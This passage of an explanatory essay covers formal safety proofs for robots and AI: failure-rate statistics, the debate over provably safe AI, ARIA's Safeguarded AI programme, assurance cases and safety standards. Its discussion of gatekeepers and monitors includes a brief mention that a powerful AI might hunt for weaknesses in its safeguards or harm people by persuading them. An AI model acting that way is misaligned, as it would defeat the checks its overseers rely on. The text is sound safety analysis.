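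Forbus's theory makes the omission easier to see because it assumes that every change in the physical world comes, directly or indirectly, from a process in the model's vocabulary. He called this the sole mechanism assumption. If braking is the only active process that affects the robot's speed, the assumption lets a program conclude that the robot will slow down. If the vocabulary has no process for being pushed, that conclusion may be wrong.

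The vocabulary is still useful as a checklist during hazard analysis. An engineer can go through sliding, tipping, spilling, heating and so on, and ask whether each could happen in the corridor, which might well reveal the oxygen cylinder. So qualitative models can remind people of kinds of things they already know about, but they can't supply a kind that nobody has put into the vocabulary.

### Combine the proof with statistics

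If all the assumptions hold and the proof is correct, the specified harm can't occur. When it does occur, then, either an assumption has failed or something is wrong with the proof or its tools. This gives

P(harm) ≤ P(an assumption fails) + P(the proof or its tools are wrong).

The inequality doesn't require the two kinds of failure to be independent. The assumptions have to include everything that connects the proof to the machine, such as the robot running the software version that the engineers verified. Harms outside the specification need separate evidence.

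Engineers can estimate the first probability by operating the robot and counting failed assumptions. If they fail at random at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in t hours is e^(−λt). At a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours, the chance of 30,000 hours without any is

e^(−30,000/10,000) = e⁻³ ≈ 5%.

If engineers see no failures in about 30,000 hours, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one per 10,000 hours. One robot would need almost three and a half years of continuous operation to reach that total, while fifty robots working 12 hours a day would need 50 days. If one failure occurs, engineers need about 47,000 hours for the same confidence.

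If they count a failure of any assumption as a failure, the same 30,000 hours cover all the assumptions. But somebody has to be able to detect each failure, because they would count an unnoticed wet floor as a success. The result also holds only if conditions stay the same, and fifty days in summer would not cover the slush that visitors' boots bring in during winter.

If the robots run for 30,000 hours without crashing, the same calculation limits the crash rate directly, without any proof. The proof is still useful because engineers can test its assumptions one at a time, for instance by braking a robot thousands of times on a test track. If the planning software changes, the evidence about floors and brakes stays valid as long as engineers prove the new software correct, whereas the count of crash-free hours would have to restart. Assumptions also usually fail more often than robots crash,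 so engineers can treat a failure as a warning.

Only some failures lead to harm. If assumptions fail once in 10,000 hours and one failure in 50 ends in a crash, there is one crash in 500,000 hours. Showing that rate directly would take about 1.5 million crash-free hours. But the 1-in-50 figure needs its own evidence, and the failures engineers stage on a test track may be milder than real ones.

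The second probability, ε, is the chance that the proof or its tools are wrong. It doesn't grow with time, because a proof is either right or wrong from the first day, so the bound for t hours is λt + ε. With one failed assumption in 10,000 hours and an ε of 1 in 1,000, the bound for an eight-hour shift is 0.08% + 0.1% = 0.18%. Nobody has good data on ε, which makes it harder to estimate than λ, but proofs and tools do turn out to be wrong. Sogokon and colleagues published their counterexample to Tiwari's rule years after he introduced it, and most of the tools in the 2026 neural network competition gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. Checking a proof with a second, independently written tool should reduce ε, but it won't find an error in a model that both tools use.

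Rare combinations of events are especially hard to find by testing. After the San Francisco accident, Cruise estimated that its cars' faulty response to a collision could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles. Even to show that the fault occurs less than once every 10 million miles, the cars would have to drive about 30 million miles without it.

### The dispute over provable safety

Some researchers want to extend proofs from robots to any powerful AI system that acts in the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that this is the only way to control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human experts at any task. They reasoned that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Under their proposal, drones and DNA synthesis machines wouldn't operate without a proof of safety.

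*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification relative to the model. A robot's safety proof has the same parts. The main argument for applying the design to advanced AI is that testing can't cover every input, and an adversary or the AI itself may find dangerous inputs that testers missed.

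Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. He points out that no drone or self-driving car on sale comes with a proof that it won't crash. Engineers formally checked the design of a computer that helped land NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars, but their result didn't guarantee a safe landing. He also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Predicting what a new virus would do to a person might require simulating the whole body, and in 2022 researchers could simulate a single minimal cell for 20 minutes.

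Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the position paper, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but says the model needs to be accurate, not exact. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on the temperature can be true without predicting the temperature. This is the same idea as over-approximation. Martinez Suñe adds that the specification can limit the probability of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero.

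For robots, Ammann's argument in this exchange is stronger. The braking proof needs a lower limit on deceleration, which can be found without simulating the molecules in the floor. But an accurate limit can still be useless. The fastest sprinters reach about 12.5 metres per second, so a model that uses this as the maximum speed of pedestrians is sound. Under the formula for passive safety, a robot using that model and moving at 2 metres per second would have to stay about 30 metres away from everyone. A limit of 1 metre per second reduces this distance to 4.61 metres, but many people walk faster than that.

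Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who was invited to co-author the position paper, doubts that useful limits exist for the cases that matter most. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that the biology such proofs would need is far beyond current science. Commenting on Ammann's reply, he called the approach "vaporware" and complained that its supporters choose well-understood, closed domains when they discuss feasibility, but talk about near-future AI in general when they argue for its importance. Another commenter asked how anyone would construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. This is the hardest question for the approach, because a system that talks to people can cause harm by persuading them.

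Hatfield-Dodds also considers runtime monitoring pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. This is a good criticism of an unconditional guarantee, but a robot's guarantee depends on assumptions, and the monitor checks them.

Omohundro's answer, in the same discussion, is to design systems so that their safety is easy to prove. A complex AI can do any calculations, but a simple program called a gatekeeper lets its output through only with a valid proof. In his example, a biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences and the gatekeeper would block all others, so the synthesis machine wouldn't have to work out which are dangerous. That makes the proof feasible, but it leaves the difficult biological judgement to the board. A hospital could similarly let its robot move only the beds that a nurse has released.

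He goes further and claims that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe. But airliners have an excellent safety record without a formal proof of their dynamics. He argues more convincingly that a powerful AI might search for weaknesses that ordinary accidents would never expose.

Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Faulty parts or a hidden modification would make even a perfect proof irrelevant. The question applies to robots as much as to AI systems, and the replies don't fully answer it.

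### What Safeguarded AI has produced

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024. It set out to show that advanced AI can do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Its founders also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

The plan has changed a good deal. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so there was less reason to train specialised ones. In the programme thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to tools for AI-assisted modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

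The first applications are in cybersecurity. An earlier American programme, HACMS, had shown that formally verified software components could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter. Software is a sensible place to start because its behaviour is already close to a formal model. The thesis mentions "robotics in human environments" only in a long list of possible applications.

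The thesis describes plans and reports no completed guarantee for a robot or any other physical machine. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page lists 31 October 2026 as the deadline for its current round of proposals. So far, the programme has provided little evidence for or against proofs about the physical world, though its change of direction suggests that its leaders expect faster progress with software. Ammann lists Dickson's problem of matching a proof to the right system among the questions that need more research.

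### Record the argument in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. It gives the proof, the brake tests and the operating statistics a place in one argument, so that a reviewer can see which claims depend on which evidence. Many engineers draw it in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which has six main elements. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, explain them. For the braking robot, they could look like this:

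| Element | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | States a claim | The robot never touches anything while it is moving |
| Strategy | Explains how smaller claims support a larger one | Argue separately about the sensor, the planner and the brake |
| Solution | Points to evidence | The safe-distance proof, and records of 99 test stops |
| Context | Fixes what the claim refers to | Ward 3, software version 2.1, speeds up to 2 m/s |
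| Assumption | States what the argument takes for granted | The brake delivers at least 1 m/s² |
| Justification | Explains why a step is acceptable | The weakest of the 99 stops reached 1.08 m/s² |

Yan and colleagues reproduce a standard example that contains the assumption "All hazards have been identified". No evidence could establish this assumption, which is an instance of the qualification problem. It would be more honest to record who searched for hazards, how, what they found and which new hazards have been discovered since.

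Assurance cases go out of date quickly because every change to the software may invalidate some of the evidence. Yan and colleagues automate much of the updating. An engineer writes each requirement in restricted English, and a program turns it into a formal statement. Depending on the requirement, a model checker (FDR or PRISM) or a theorem prover (Isabelle) then checks the statement against a RoboChart model of the robot's software. Another program adds the result to the assurance case. If only the software model changes, the whole update can run automatically. Their case studies include a robot that removes screws, a mail delivery robot and a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle.

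Abeywickrama and colleagues built a similar tool, PRISM2GSN, for their nuclear inspection robot. Whenever an engineer saves a file of PRISM properties, the tool runs PRISM again and rebuilds the argument, with one sub-goal for each property. Engineers still have to link the FDR results by hand and insert the labels that will connect claims to runtime monitors, which are left for future work.

Automation keeps the evidence up to date, but it can't tell whether a formula means what its label says. One of the robot's properties carries the description that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The printed formula is

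P ≥ 1 [eventually (radiation = warning and mode = Caution)].

This requires only that the two conditions are certain to occur together at some point. A robot that slows down at the first warning and ignores every later one would satisfy it, yet the tool would record a successful check under the stronger description. A separate FDR check compares the speed command with each radiation reading, so the controller may be fine, but a reviewer who read only the generated argument would believe so for the wrong reason.

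### Do standards and the law require proof?

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. It requires a risk assessment, sets rules for safety functions such as emergency stops, and now covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. Manufacturers can show compliance through inspections, tests, measurements and design reviews, without a formal proof. The standard doesn't cover service robots in public places, so it wouldn't apply to the braking robot in a hospital corridor.

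For many safety functions, such standards call for performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Demonstrating that by operation alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure. Manufacturers therefore calculate the figure from the components' failure rates and how the components are connected. The figure covers failures of the safety hardware but not conditions in the environment, such as how often the floor is wet.

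UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, mainly covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case (an assurance case about safety) and an independent assessment of that case. It lists many topics the case must address, but does not prescribe a number of test miles or a method of verification. After deployment, the company must keep measuring whether the claims in the case still hold. Of the three documents here, UL 4600 suits an open environment best, because it expects the company to look for assumptions that have failed.

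The EU Machinery Regulation is law, and most of it is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must assess the risks, keep technical documentation and design control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks. If a machine relies on a self-evolving machine-learning component for a safety function, an outside body has to assess it. The regulation doesn't require a formal proof.

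A manufacturer can use a proof as evidence under all three, but some other standards encourage it more directly. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends formal methods most strongly for the highest level of integrity, and the aviation supplement DO-333 explains how formal analysis can replace some tests of aircraft software. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators have jointly published principles that emphasise keeping safety documentation current throughout a system's life.

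### Questions for a reviewer

- Which machine does the proof describe? The answer should name the software version, the type of brake and the maximum load, and someone should have compared them with the robot that will actually operate.
- For each assumption, what happens to the result without it? If the proof succeeds without any of them, the requirement may be true for a trivial reason.
- Who measured the assumptions, where and in which months? How many failures did they see, and could they have missed any?
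- Which assumptions depend on people following instructions? Do those people include children, visitors or patients who are confused?
- How many sensors could one attacker deceive at the same time?
- When a monitor reports a failed assumption, what does the robot do next, and whom could that hurt?
- Which harms did the team discuss and leave out of the specification, and why?
- Which programs have to be free of bugs for the proof to be right, and has anyone checked the result with a different one?
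- Does each formula in the assurance case mean the same as the English sentence beside it?
- What was the last assumption that the team added, and what made them add it? If the list hasn't changed since the first field trial, ask who has been looking.
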